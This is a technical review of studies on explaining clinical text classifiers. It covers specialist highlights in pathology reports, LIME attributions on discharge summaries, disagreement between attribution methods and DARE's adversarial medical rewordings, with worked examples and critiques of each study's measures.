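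Macro F1 gives every site equal weight, so swings like these make small differences in it hard to trust. Thyroid's rise from 0 to 0.226 adds about 0.003 to the average, almost as much as the base model gained from all 96,679 highlights. Metzner and colleagues report margins of error of about 0.007 for macro F1, but they appear to have calculated these as if it were a simple proportion of 22,012 reports. Eight sites have fewer than ten test reports each, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

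### Why 4% of a report can satisfy a specialist

The average report has 579 words and the average highlight has 14, or about 4% of the text. About a third of the training highlights have five words or fewer.

Specialists highlight text after reading the report, so they can leave out information given elsewhere in it. Suppose a report is headed "right breast, core biopsy" and the specialist highlights "ductal carcinoma, grade 2". A colleague who can see the full report would consider the highlight a good reason to label the cancer as breast cancer. But ductal carcinomas also occur in the pancreas and salivary glands, so those four words alone don't give a classifier enough information to determine the site.

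*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives a real example from outside medicine. In a task to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and the classifier could not confirm the claim from the marked words alone.

Omissions like this can lower a classifier's accuracy. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested a reading-comprehension classifier that was right 68% of the time on full texts and 74% on human rationales alone. The advantage disappeared when they removed about 40% of the rationale's words at random. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. If this also holds for pathology reports, specialists should highlight generously when the highlights are for training, even though a short highlight is quicker for a colleague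 to read.

Metzner and colleagues tested how much the highlights contribute by training separate models on the highlights alone and on the reports with the highlighted text removed, then evaluating both on full reports.

| Trained on | Base model: accuracy | Base model: macro F1 | Phrase-level model: accuracy | Phrase-level model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights only | 0.801 | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.426 |
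| Reports without the highlights | 0.881 | 0.553 | 0.900 | 0.579 |
| Full reports | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |

They conclude that the highlights contain only part of the information the model needs. But 80% accuracy is impressive for a model that was trained on snippets of about 14 words and then classified reports 40 times as long. That difference in length probably caused some of its errors.

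Removing the highlights hardly affected accuracy, probably because pathology reports repeat information. A report without the words "ductal carcinoma, grade 2" still has "right breast" in its heading and perhaps again in the description of the sample. The larger drop in macro F1 suggests that the highlights matter more for rare cancers, where the model has fewer examples to learn from.

### Filtering highlights by sufficiency

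If some highlights leave out too much, removing them might help. Metzner and colleagues scored each highlight with a formula from Carton, Rathore and Tan:

score = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | full report) − p(ŷ | highlight alone))

Here ŷ is the site the classifier predicts from the full report, and p is the probability it gives that site. They call the result "sufficiency", and a higher value is better, whereas a lower value is better when sufficiency is defined as the fall in p. For example, if the classifier gives breast 0.95 from the full report and 0.70 from the highlight alone, the fall is 0.25 and their score is 0.75.

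The lenient filter kept highlights scoring above 0.2 (a fall of less than 0.80) and removed 2.6% of them. The strict filter kept those scoring above 0.817 (a fall of less than 0.183) and removed 16%. So most highlights were sufficient by this measure, but they were a poor substitute for full reports in training.

Both filters raised the base model's macro F1, but the strict filter lowered the phrase-level model's from 0.617 to 0.610. Metzner and colleagues chose the lenient threshold because it gave the best results of those they tried, so its results may be better than they would be on new data.

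One problem is that ŷ, the classifier's prediction, may be wrong. If the classifier mistakes pancreatic cancer for breast cancer, a highlight that clearly points to the pancreas gets a low score and may be discarded.

The score also tends to be higher for common cancers. The strict filter kept 95% of the highlights for breast cancer, by far the most common site, but only 70% of those for pancreatic cancer. Metzner and colleagues doubt that specialists highlight rare cancers less well, and think the model is more confident about sites that appear often in its training data. If they are right, the filter would remove useful examples of the cancers that already have the fewest.

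Carton, Rathore and Tan had identified a related flaw. Their classifier for abusive comments predicted "no attack" even when it received no text, so an empty rationale for that label scored almost perfectly. They proposed correcting for the score of an empty text, but the formula Metzner and colleagues used doesn't do this. If their classifier tends to predict "breast" when given little information, even an uninformative highlight from a breast cancer report could pass the filter.

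Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested the idea behind such filters on six non-medical datasets and four small language models. The models were generally right more often on the texts where the score fell most without the surrounding context, although the researchers had expected them to do better on texts whose rationales were sufficient by themselves. This is partly because they measured the score for the correct label, which cannot fall by more than 0.10 if the model gives that label only 0.10 on the full text. But the result also shows that a small fall does not necessarily indicate a good rationale, and Kamp and colleagues advise against using sufficiency to decide which information to prioritise in training.

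### Whether the model attends to the specialists' words

Metzner and colleagues assume that all the highlights are plausible because specialists made them. This is a reasonable starting point, and SEER's procedure includes some checking, because a second registrar reviews disagreements and can add or remove highlights. But they do not report how much the specialists agreed with each other, or any ratings of the highlights. No specialist rated the words that the trained models treated as important.

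Instead, for 2,446 test reports with highlights, Metzner and colleagues measured the overlap between the specialist's highlight and the 10%, 5% or 2% of words to which the phrase-level model gave the most attention. They call the result "rationale coverage", which suggests the share of highlighted words that were among the model's top words. However, their chart's caption describes the share of the model's top words that were in the highlight.

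Coverage was highest for the model trained on reports and highlights. The model trained on extra reports had about the same coverage with word-level attention but lower coverage with phrase-level attention. Training on highlights alone gave the lowest coverage. The model trained on reports without the highlighted text had about the same coverage as the one trained on full reports, so it had learned from the rest of the text to attend to words like those highlighted. The models picked out up to 60% of the same highlighted words. Metzner and colleagues conclude that training on highlights makes explanations only slightly better than training on extra reports.

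The overlap scores may be too high for short highlights. The position of each highlight had been lost, so the study counted every occurrence of the highlighted text as highlighted. Half of the prostate highlights in the training data are one or two words long. If a specialist marked "prostate" once, the model could get credit for attending to the word anywhere in the report.

Metzner and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions, but they did not test whether removing their model's top words changes its predictions.

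### Where to spend specialists' time

Metzner and colleagues advise labelling more reports if the goal is accuracy. If no more reports are available, they recommend highlighting all the existing ones, and they suggest that highlights for rare cancers may be worth collecting. Highlights may also be worthwhile if explanations are the priority.

The advice about accuracy is sensible for cancer registries, whose staff already label reports routinely. It is less certain elsewhere, because the study compared equal numbers of highlights and labelled reports without measuring how long each takes. Labelling a new report requires reading it, while a specialist already reading a report may need only a few seconds to highlight a phrase. Metzner and colleagues agree with earlier research that collecting the label and the highlight together gives the most benefit for the effort.

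The advice is also based on one task, one family of models and one way of using highlights. In preliminary tests, Metzner and colleagues tried two other ways with the base model, which had a macro F1 of 0.547 without highlights. Training the model to predict which words specialists had highlighted lowered the score to 0.525. Adding an attention layer guided by the highlights raised it to 0.573, more than the 0.562 from using the highlights as extra examples. This result doesn't support their statement that extra examples worked best, although the new layer might have helped even without the highlights.

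Other studies find that results depend on how models are trained on rationales. Carton, Kanoria and Tan improved accuracy by 0.4% to 3% on three non-medical datasets with methods that included ignoring unhelpful rationales and penalising missed words more heavily. Kamp and colleagues trained models' attention on human rationales, with mixed results. The largest benefit they describe was for BERT, an older language model, whose F1 score for recognising arguments rose by 14% on unfamiliar topics and 1% on familiar ones. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that, for large language models that learn from written rationales, only one of the tested training methods was consistently better than training on labels alone.

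## Word highlights on hospital discharge summaries

If an explanation highlights "and", "Your" and a row of underscores, a clinician can see that something is wrong without comparing it to expert markings. The explanation may be inaccurate, or the classifier may really depend on those things. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) got highlights like these from LIME, which deletes words and measures how the classifier's score changes. They mostly blame LIME, but several of their results would also make sense if the classifier was bad and LIME's explanations were accurate.

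The classifier predicts from a discharge summary whether a patient with kidney stones stayed in hospital longer than the median. Miok and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a transformer, on the first 1,024 tokens of each of 467 summaries from MIMIC-IV. They don't report its accuracy, but Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of model on the same summaries in *TT-XAI* and got about 67% right. Always predicting "long" would get 53% right, so the classifier may well have learned to base some predictions on poor evidence. The researchers themselves judged that the highlights look wrong, and no clinician rated them.

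### How LIME scores the words of a note

Take an invented note, "Fever and chills and stent", to which a classifier gives a long-stay score of 0.85. LIME works in five steps:

1. List the distinct words. There are four, because "and" counts once.
2. Draw a random number of words to delete, then pick that many at random. Every occurrence of a chosen word goes.
3. Run the classifier on the variant, and repeat with many more variants.
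4. Give more weight to variants that keep more of the note.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words are present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

| Variant | Deleted | Classifier's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever chills stent | "and" | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| and chills and stent | "fever" | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Fever and and stent | "chills" | 0.75 | 0.87 |
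| Fever stent | "and", "chills" | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| chills | "fever", "and", "stent" | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Only one linear formula fits all five scores:

score = 0.20 + 0.30 × fever + 0.20 × stent + 0.10 × chills + 0.05 × and

Each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A real classifier is rarely this tidy, so LIME picks the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β · zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

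where yᵢ is the score of variant i, zᵢ records which words it contains, πᵢ is its weight, and λ discourages large coefficients.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that LIME gives sensible attributions for linear models and simple decision trees. Their guarantee is much weaker for long texts, because the number of text variants it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. That is a worst case, but LIME's default of 5,000 variants is less reassuring for a discharge summary with hundreds of distinct words than for a short review. The attributions also depend on how the variants are weighted. In one of their examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction under one weighting setting and in favour of it under another.

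The second step also affects which words rank highest. Deleting "and" may remove forty instances from a long summary, while deleting "ureteral" removes two. A common word can get a large attribution because deleting it disrupts so much of the text.

### Deleting the top words, and breaking a note

In their first demonstration, Miok and colleagues used LIME to explain the classifier's predictions on 20 test summaries, then deleted the ten top-ranked words from each, starting with the highest. The classifier's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Deleting random words lowered it more gradually. So at least the words at the top of LIME's lists mattered to this classifier.

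Miok and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked words contribute little and that long lists lead users to read too much into them. Shorter lists are probably a good idea, but this test doesn't isolate the effect of those words, because it deleted them last, when confidence had already fallen. Deleting only the sixth-ranked word from an intact summary would be a fairer test of that word. It would also help to know which words caused the early drop, since "sepsis" and a row of underscores would lead to very different conclusions about the classifier.

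Another demonstration used an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain. Miok and colleagues made 500 variants of it, of which 86 (17.2%) scored above 0.75 for a long stay. One that scored 0.778 included the fragment "type diabetes, chronic disease. presented with pain".

This is a typical LIME variant. It is missing 19 of the original's 36 distinct words, and LIME deletes about half on average. At the default setting, the variant would still have a weight of about 0.46 in the fit, so LIME's attributions depend heavily on how a classifier scores text that no doctor would write.

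The 17.2% is harder to interpret, because Miok and colleagues don't report the original note's score. If it was 0.80, most variants lowered it, as they should. If it was 0.40, deleting words made the classifier much more confident, which would be alarming. The original note was also unlike the training data, since it was very short and described a cardiac patient. The variant that scored 0.778 still mentions diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, so a physician forced to guess might also choose a long stay.

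### What filtering changes

For the remaining demonstration, Miok and colleagues pooled the ten top-ranked tokens from each of the 20 summaries. Underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your" were prominent among the 200 pooled tokens. Counting across summaries favours such tokens, because "and" can appear in all 20 lists, while a medical term can appear only in the lists for summaries that contain it.

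The researchers then removed stopwords, symbols and other trivial tokens. The new list included "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder with a camera) and "ureteral", and looked like something a urologist might write. The explanation had become more plausible only because the researchers had stopped displaying some of the tokens. The classifier, its predictions and LIME's scores had not changed.

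Suppose LIME gives these attributions for one summary, where a positive number favours a long stay:

| Token | Attribution | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| three underscores | +0.21 | hidden |
| "Your" | −0.12 | hidden |
| "no" | −0.10 | hidden |
| "fever" | +0.06 | shown |
| "ureteral" | +0.04 | shown |

The absolute values of the attributions add up to 0.53, of which the filtered list shows 0.10. The list also misleads the clinician about the patient, because it shows "fever" as a reason for a long stay when the summary reads "no fever". Miok and colleagues recognise that filtering can discard words that matter in context, and suggest detecting medical phrases first.

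A filter does sometimes remove noise. If "and" ranks third in one run of LIME and fortieth in the next, its rank is due to random sampling. Its attribution may also reflect only that deleting it breaks the grammar.

Stopwords can matter to a model, though. In *Beyond Label Attention*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2024) studied an ICD classifier whose attention highlighted "and" for a postoperative wound infection. They broke the token's internal representation into simpler components and found one associated with wounds failing to heal. Their method linked 91% of the highlighted stopwords to the right code, compared with 37% for a random decomposition. This finding explains a stopword's high attention weight better than a high LIME score, because LIME deletes the word itself and leaves the wound vocabulary in the text. But *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting stopwords and punctuation consistently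 lowered language models' scores on two benchmarks.

The underscores are more suspicious. In *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), three underscores replace each name, date and other identifier. A patient who stays for two weeks probably sees more doctors and has more dated events than one who leaves the next morning, so the summary will contain more underscores. A classifier could use them to estimate the length of stay without using any medical information.

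"Your" may work in a similar way. It probably comes from the instructions to the patient, which tend to appear near the end of a summary. Because the classifier reads only the first 1,024 tokens, it would see these instructions mainly in short summaries, which may come from short stays. Nobody has tested either idea on this classifier. A simple test would be to replace the blanks with invented names and dates and check whether the score changes. If it does, a filter that hides underscores also hides the classifier's dependence on the document's format.

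The filtered list can also include words about events after admission, and filtering makes this problem harder to notice. Doctors finish a discharge summary when the stay is over, so "cystoscopy" may refer to a procedure done on the third day. The word makes clinical sense, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict length of stay when the patient arrives. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) describes a better design for that purpose, which keeps only the sections of the summary that contain information known at admission.

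### Faults of the explainer and faults of the classifier

The original LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), gives a clear example of odd highlights that correctly showed what a classifier relied on. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The highlights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

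The classifier was right only 57.3% of the time on a separate set of websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but higher on the websites, at 69.0%. In another experiment, online workers with no expertise in machine learning chose words to delete from LIME's explanations, and the retrained classifiers also did better on the websites. The workers would not have known what to delete if the researchers had filtered out header words to make the highlights look better.

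High confidence on broken text can also come from the classifier itself. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced a question about how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When they trained the model to be less certain about such remnants, the shortest questions that preserved its answers grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average, with no loss of accuracy. The method of measuring importance had not changed, so the original model caused at least part of the problem.

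The same symptom can therefore have either cause, and a test has to separate them.

| Symptom | Fault of the explainer | Fault of the classifier | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopword ranks high | too few variants | it relies on the word | rerun LIME, then delete only that word |
| Broken text scores high | it bases attributions on unrealistic text | it is confident about almost anything | score short but fluent notes |
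| "kidney" appears without "chronic" and "disease" | it scores words separately | it reacts to "kidney" alone | delete the phrase, then each word |

Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's faults, because the variants of the text it generates are random. This worry is reasonable, especially for long summaries, but they don't report running LIME twice on the same summary.

### Phrases, keywords and retraining

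Miok and colleagues recommend explanations built from phrases or medical concepts. If LIME deletes "chronic kidney disease" as a unit, it has fewer units to score and leaves fewer broken phrases in the text. But the choice of units limits what LIME can detect. If the units are all medical concepts, it can't show that the classifier depends on underscores.

Miok and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *TT-XAI*. Their "focused LIME" deletes only keywords and medical entities. To compare it with ordinary LIME, they deleted each method's top-ranked words from 20 long-stay cases and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's falling score. A smaller area means a faster fall. The area was 0.668 for focused LIME and 0.742 for ordinary LIME. This suggests that focused LIME ranked influential words better, but 20 cases are few, and the test doesn't show whether something outside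 the keyword list mattered more.

*TT-XAI* also trains a new classifier on keywords alone, a method called distillation. A program picks out the most central words and phrases in each summary and joins them into a string, which replaces the original text.

| Token limit | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 68.8% |
| 512 | 63.8% | 74.1% |
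| 1,024 | 67.5% | 73.9% |

Miok and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of irrelevant text. But the program chooses keywords from the whole summary, which often exceeds 6,000 tokens, while the other classifier receives only the beginning. Some of the improvement may come from information about the later part of the stay.

Distillation is less misleading than filtering the display, because the new classifier never receives the discarded words. If a hospital uses the keyword classifier, a highlight on "ureteral" can faithfully explain its prediction, but not the prediction of the original classifier, which may still depend on underscores. The keyword program also ignores words of fewer than three letters, so "no fever" may reach the new classifier as "fever", and the clinician would then see a faithful explanation of a prediction based on the wrong facts.

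In the *TT-XAI* study, three medical specialists rated summaries of reasoning that a language model had written about ten patients, with or without the keywords in its prompt. They did not rate highlights. The average rating was 2.58 out of 5 without keywords and 3.15 with them. Most of the gain came from one specialist, whose average rose from 1.55 to 3.00. The other two specialists' combined average rose from 3.09 to 3.22. Like Gemini's highlights, these ratings are not evidence about a classifier's explanations.

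A third remedy is to use suspicious highlights to change the training data. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, predicted whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery, using notes written beforehand. SHAP showed that their classifier relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", which can reveal a decision doctors have already made. The team masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model. They report that the new model's probabilities were better calibrated and that it relied less on the masked words, but its discrimination did not consistently improve and it missed more next-day discharges.

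Their method masks a word only if it has a high SHAP score and is on a list they wrote in advance, so it would miss any cue they hadn't listed. It can also remove legitimate evidence, since a surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" may have good medical reasons.

In a companion study, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), the improvement in calibration after masking may have little to do with the masking itself. After masking, three of the four classifiers that combined notes with other patient data never predicted a next-day discharge, yet their probability errors fell from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03. The published precision and recall imply that about 23% of patients went home the next day in the first evaluation and only about 4% in the second. When an event is that rare, a model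 can achieve a low error by nearly always predicting that it won't happen.

### Five methods, five lists

Replacing LIME with another method would probably produce a different list, even for the same prediction. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on a classifier that sorts medical abstracts into five disease categories. They used LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods, and occlusion, which masks one token at a time. For each pair of methods, they measured the overlap between the two lists of 20 top-ranked tokens by intersection over union.

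| Category | Share of abstracts classified correctly | Average overlap between methods |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms | 85.7% | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| General conditions | 6.0% | 0.17 |

The overall average was 0.27, which means two lists of equal length would share about 43% of their words. This is far from agreement but well above chance. Two random lists of 20 words from an abstract of 200 different words would share about two words, for an overlap of 0.05.

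Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more where the classifier performs better. They measured accuracy on 1,000 abstracts per category but based each overlap figure on a single abstract. All five methods picked "metastatic" in the cancer abstract but shared no word in the general one, which was about jaw pain. Another pair of abstracts might have given the opposite result.

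Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Occlusion measures the effect of masking one token while the rest remain, whereas LIME estimates a word's effect across variants of the text that have lost many other words. LIME can therefore give a repeated diagnosis a high score when occlusion gives it a low one. Methods can also agree and still be unfaithful to the classifier, because they may share a weakness, such as reacting to broken text.

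A plausible word can also reveal a weakness in the classifier. In the same study, the model labelled an abstract about the safety of outpatient lung biopsies as neoplasms, and SHAP attributed the error mainly to "biopsy". A stopword filter would not remove that word, and a clinician might accept it as a reason for a cancer label without noticing that the abstract was about the procedure.

A developer with five lists to choose from may be tempted to show users the one that looks most clinical, which would have the same effect as the stopword filter.

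## Measuring how small medical rewordings change an explanation

Two doctors can describe the same patient in slightly different words. If a classifier gives both notes the same code but highlights different words in each, a reader can't tell which highlights to believe. In *DARE* (2023), Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard searched for small changes to medical text that keep the prediction but alter the attributions as much as possible. In hospital discharge summaries, replacing at most one word in 200 made one common method's attributions unrelated, on average, to the original ones.

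Ivankay and colleagues also wanted to build medical plausibility into the test, because they worry most about unfaithful explanations that convince an expert, which they call "convincing lies". They used replacement words suited to medical text and measured how much of the medical meaning remained. But no clinician took part, and the similarity score used in place of a clinician's judgement has serious faults. The study is good evidence that attributions are fragile, but much weaker evidence about plausibility.

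### A ratio of two changes

The measure, r(s), compares the change in the explanation with the change in the text:

r(s) = max over s̃ of d[A(s̃), A(s)] / dₛ(s̃, s)

Here s is the original text and s̃ is a reworded version. A(s) is the list of attributions, d is the distance between two such lists, and dₛ is the distance between the two texts. The measure includes only rewordings that leave the classifier's prediction unchanged. A high r(s) means that a small rewording can change the explanation a lot.

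The distance between two lists of attributions is (1 − cosine)/2, where cosine is their cosine similarity. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if every attribution has changed sign, so the distance runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a classifier predicts heart failure from the invented note "furosemide for worsening breathlessness", and a doctor changes "worsening" to "increasing".

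| Word | Attribution before | Attribution after |
|---|---|---|
| "furosemide" | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| "worsening", then "increasing" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "breathlessness" | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The cosine is 0.09, so the attribution distance is about 0.46. If the texts have a similarity of 0.95, the text distance is 0.05 and the ratio is about 9. Replacing "furosemide" with "aspirin" might give a larger attribution distance, perhaps 0.60, but if it lowered the text similarity to 0.70, the ratio would be only 2. If these were the only two rewordings, r(s) would be the larger ratio, 9.

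Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) had introduced this ratio for general text in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. One of their examples shows why they divide by the text distance. Two rewordings of a news item about Intel changed the attributions by almost the same amount, but the fluent one scored 20, while the one containing the phrase "insert a dies that summing support", which any reader would notice, scored 4.

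Discharge summaries usually have several codes, so Ivankay and colleagues require a rewording to leave the whole set of predicted codes unchanged, and they sum the attributions for all of those codes. But a coder sees a separate highlight for each code, and the sum can hide changes in the individual highlights. For example, the sum would stay the same if two codes swapped highlights.

### Where medicine enters the test

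The replacement words come from a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it. Earlier tests used synonym lists or a model trained on general text, whose vocabulary overlapped little with medical writing. Ivankay and colleagues tried several models on each dataset and counted how often the original word was among each model's top five predictions.

PubMedBERT, a model for biomedical articles, scored highest on cancer abstracts, with 91% against 79% for the general model BERT. Clinical-Longformer scored highest on discharge summaries, with 87% against BERT's 68%, although its developers had already trained it on these hospital records. On patients' drug reviews, a general model scored 75% and PubMedBERT 70%, so Ivankay and colleagues used the general model.

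These models suggest words that fit the context but are often not synonyms. For example, "heart", "kidney" and "respiratory" all fit in "the patient has ___ failure". A synonym list would avoid this problem but would lack many of the terms.

The other medical component is the text distance, which Ivankay and colleagues take from a model described in *Measurement of Semantic Textual Similarity in Clinical Texts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2020). The model predicts how similar in meaning an expert would judge two sentences to be. *DARE* calls the result MedSTS, after a dataset of clinical sentence pairs from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

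DARE's search ranks the words of a text by how strongly a slight change to each would shift the attributions. It works down the list, skipping stopwords, and tries a few replacements for each word. It keeps a replacement if the prediction stays the same and the attributions move further from the original ones. The search stops when it reaches a limit on the number of changed words.

The paper describes this search as maximising r(s), but the published algorithm chooses words by comparing only attribution distances. With the two invented rewordings above, it would keep "aspirin" and report a ratio of 2, missing the ratio of 9. The medical similarity score measures how far the text has moved, but the algorithm does not use it to keep the rewording close to the original.

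### Fragile attributions on three kinds of text

Ivankay and colleagues tested one classifier on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | What the classifier predicts | Most words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallmarks of Cancer | 1,852 article abstracts | which of ten biological traits of cancer an abstract discusses | 5% |
| Drug Reviews | 215,063 reviews by patients | the patient's rating, in five levels | 5% |
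| MIMIC-III | 59,647 discharge summaries | the 50 most common ICD codes | 0.5% |

They compared attention and Integrated Gradients with two other methods, Saliency and DeepLIFT. Saliency scores a word by the gradient alone. DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on the text with its activity on a neutral reference input, and divides the difference in output among the words. Each cell below gives the average cosine between the original and altered attributions, followed by r.

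| Dataset | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | 0.67; 0.76 | −0.09; 2.6 | 0.06; 2.2 | 0.66; 0.77 |
| Drug reviews | 0.89; 0.69 | 0.25; 4.1 | 0.48; 3.3 | 0.72; 2.1 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.35; 3.1 | 0.08; 2.9 | 0.00; 2.8 | 0.70; 0.94 |

The most striking result was for Integrated Gradients on discharge summaries, where the average cosine fell to zero although the search changed at most about a dozen words in summaries averaging 2,500. Results varied widely between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some explanations changed much less than others.

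Attention scores as far more stable partly because of how stability is measured. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two sets of them can't fall below zero, and their distance can't exceed 0.5. Even unrelated sets can have a high cosine; for two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. Attention's 0.66 on cancer abstracts may therefore reflect a large change. Saliency in its usual form has the same advantage, because it ignores the sign of the gradient. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give positive and negative scores, so they can be compared with each other more fairly.

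### Checking one result

For cancer abstracts and Integrated Gradients, the average cosine is 0.06 and the average text similarity is 0.79:

r = ((1 − 0.06)/2) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.47 / 0.21 ≈ 2.2

After training designed to make explanations stable, the cosine is 0.65 and the similarity 0.78, which gives 0.175/0.22, or about 0.8.

The appendix to *DARE* names the two distances but gives no formulas, so this calculation uses formulas inferred from the results. The 2022 paper gives formulas that halve both distances, which would make the first result about 4.5. But that paper's examples don't fit its formula for text distance. The clumsy rewording of the Intel story had a text similarity of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.28 between attributions. Halving both distances gives 8, while halving only the attribution distance gives the published 4.

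The same calculation reproduces 27 of the 32 constants in *DARE* to within rounding. This suggests that Ivankay and colleagues divided one average by another, although they define a method's robustness as the average of r(s) over all the texts. The difference matters because some altered texts have a published similarity of 1.0, so their text distance is zero or close to it, which would make r(s) undefined or very large. Dividing the averages avoids this problem but hides the texts with the least stable explanations.

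### Training classifiers to have stable explanations

Ivankay and colleagues tested two remedies. The simpler one, adversarial training, looks for rewordings that make the classifier's predictions worse and trains the classifier to classify those texts correctly too. It doesn't use the explanations, but earlier work had found that it makes them more stable.

The other remedy, FAR (a framework for attributional robustness), does use them. It alternates between two steps:

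1. Find a reworded text that maximises (1 − γ) × prediction error + γ × attribution distance.
2. Adjust the classifier to minimise (1 − δ) × prediction error + δ × attribution distance on that text.

The weights γ and δ lie between 0 and 1. For cancer abstracts both were 0.85, which put most of the weight on keeping the explanation the same. FAR came from image classification, where tiny changes to pixels always produce another valid image. Changing words doesn't always produce valid text, so Ivankay and colleagues used DARE's search to find the altered texts.

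The next table shows the effect on Integrated Gradients, along with the classifier's F1 on unaltered text.

| Dataset | Training | Cosine | Text similarity | r | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts | ordinary | 0.06 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| Cancer abstracts | adversarial | 0.46 | 0.79 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Cancer abstracts | FAR | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Drug reviews | ordinary | 0.48 | 0.92 | 3.3 | 0.90 |
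| Drug reviews | adversarial | 0.49 | 0.91 | 2.8 | 0.92 |
| Drug reviews | FAR | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Discharge summaries | ordinary | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries | adversarial | 0.00 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.60 |

FAR made explanations much more stable on both datasets where Ivankay and colleagues tried it, cutting r by 38% to 76% across the four attribution methods. They trained it with Integrated Gradients alone, but the other three methods improved too, which suggests that the classifier itself changed. By contrast, when Edin and colleagues trained on marked evidence, attention improved but Input×Gradient hardly did.

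F1 on cancer abstracts fell by nine points. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.62, so a larger share of the predicted labels were wrong. There was no such loss on drug reviews.

The comparison with adversarial training also favours FAR. The test uses DARE's search, which also produced FAR's training texts, while adversarial training used a different search. Altered texts made up 60% of each training batch for FAR and 30% for adversarial training. Some of FAR's advantage may therefore come from training on more texts altered in the same way as the test texts.

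The study has no FAR result for discharge summaries, its only clinical records. This is probably because the summaries are very long, and Ivankay and colleagues say that FAR needs powerful processors to keep all the intermediate steps of the attribution calculation in memory.

Adversarial training is therefore the only remedy tested on hospital notes, and it helped less than a reader would infer from the constants. For Integrated Gradients, r fell from 2.8 to 2.5 with no change in the cosine, because the altered texts became less similar to the originals. DeepLIFT's r fell from 2.9 to 1.9, mostly for the same reason, as the cosine rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Had the text similarity stayed at 0.84 instead of falling to 0.77, r would have been about 2.75. Ivankay and colleagues count less similar texts as a success, since a reader is more likely to notice the change. But their search doesn't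 take similarity into account, so a lower score doesn't show that subtler rewordings would have failed.

### A similarity score in place of a clinician

In the main example in *DARE*, a patient writes that the antidepressant Zoloft had "no side effects except sexual dysfunction". The search changes "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction", and the similarity score is 0.93. A doctor would regard these as different side effects with different consequences for treatment. Other published examples have the same problem. The scores apply to the whole text, which usually contains other changes too.

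| Original | Altered | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "blood sugar control" | "blood glucose control" | 1.0 |
| "blood sugar control" | "blood pressure control" | 1.0 |
| antidepressants "have either: made me more anxious" | "have never made me more anxious" | 0.97 |
| "breast cancer cell invasion" | "breast cancer cell proliferation" | 0.72 |
| a mother aged 98, and a decision to "stop the medication" | aged 8, and a decision to "try the medication" | 0.76 |

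The first two rows come from the same review of a diabetes drug, and both altered versions got a perfect score. "Blood glucose" is the kind of harmless rewording the test is supposed to find, but "blood pressure" is a different measurement.

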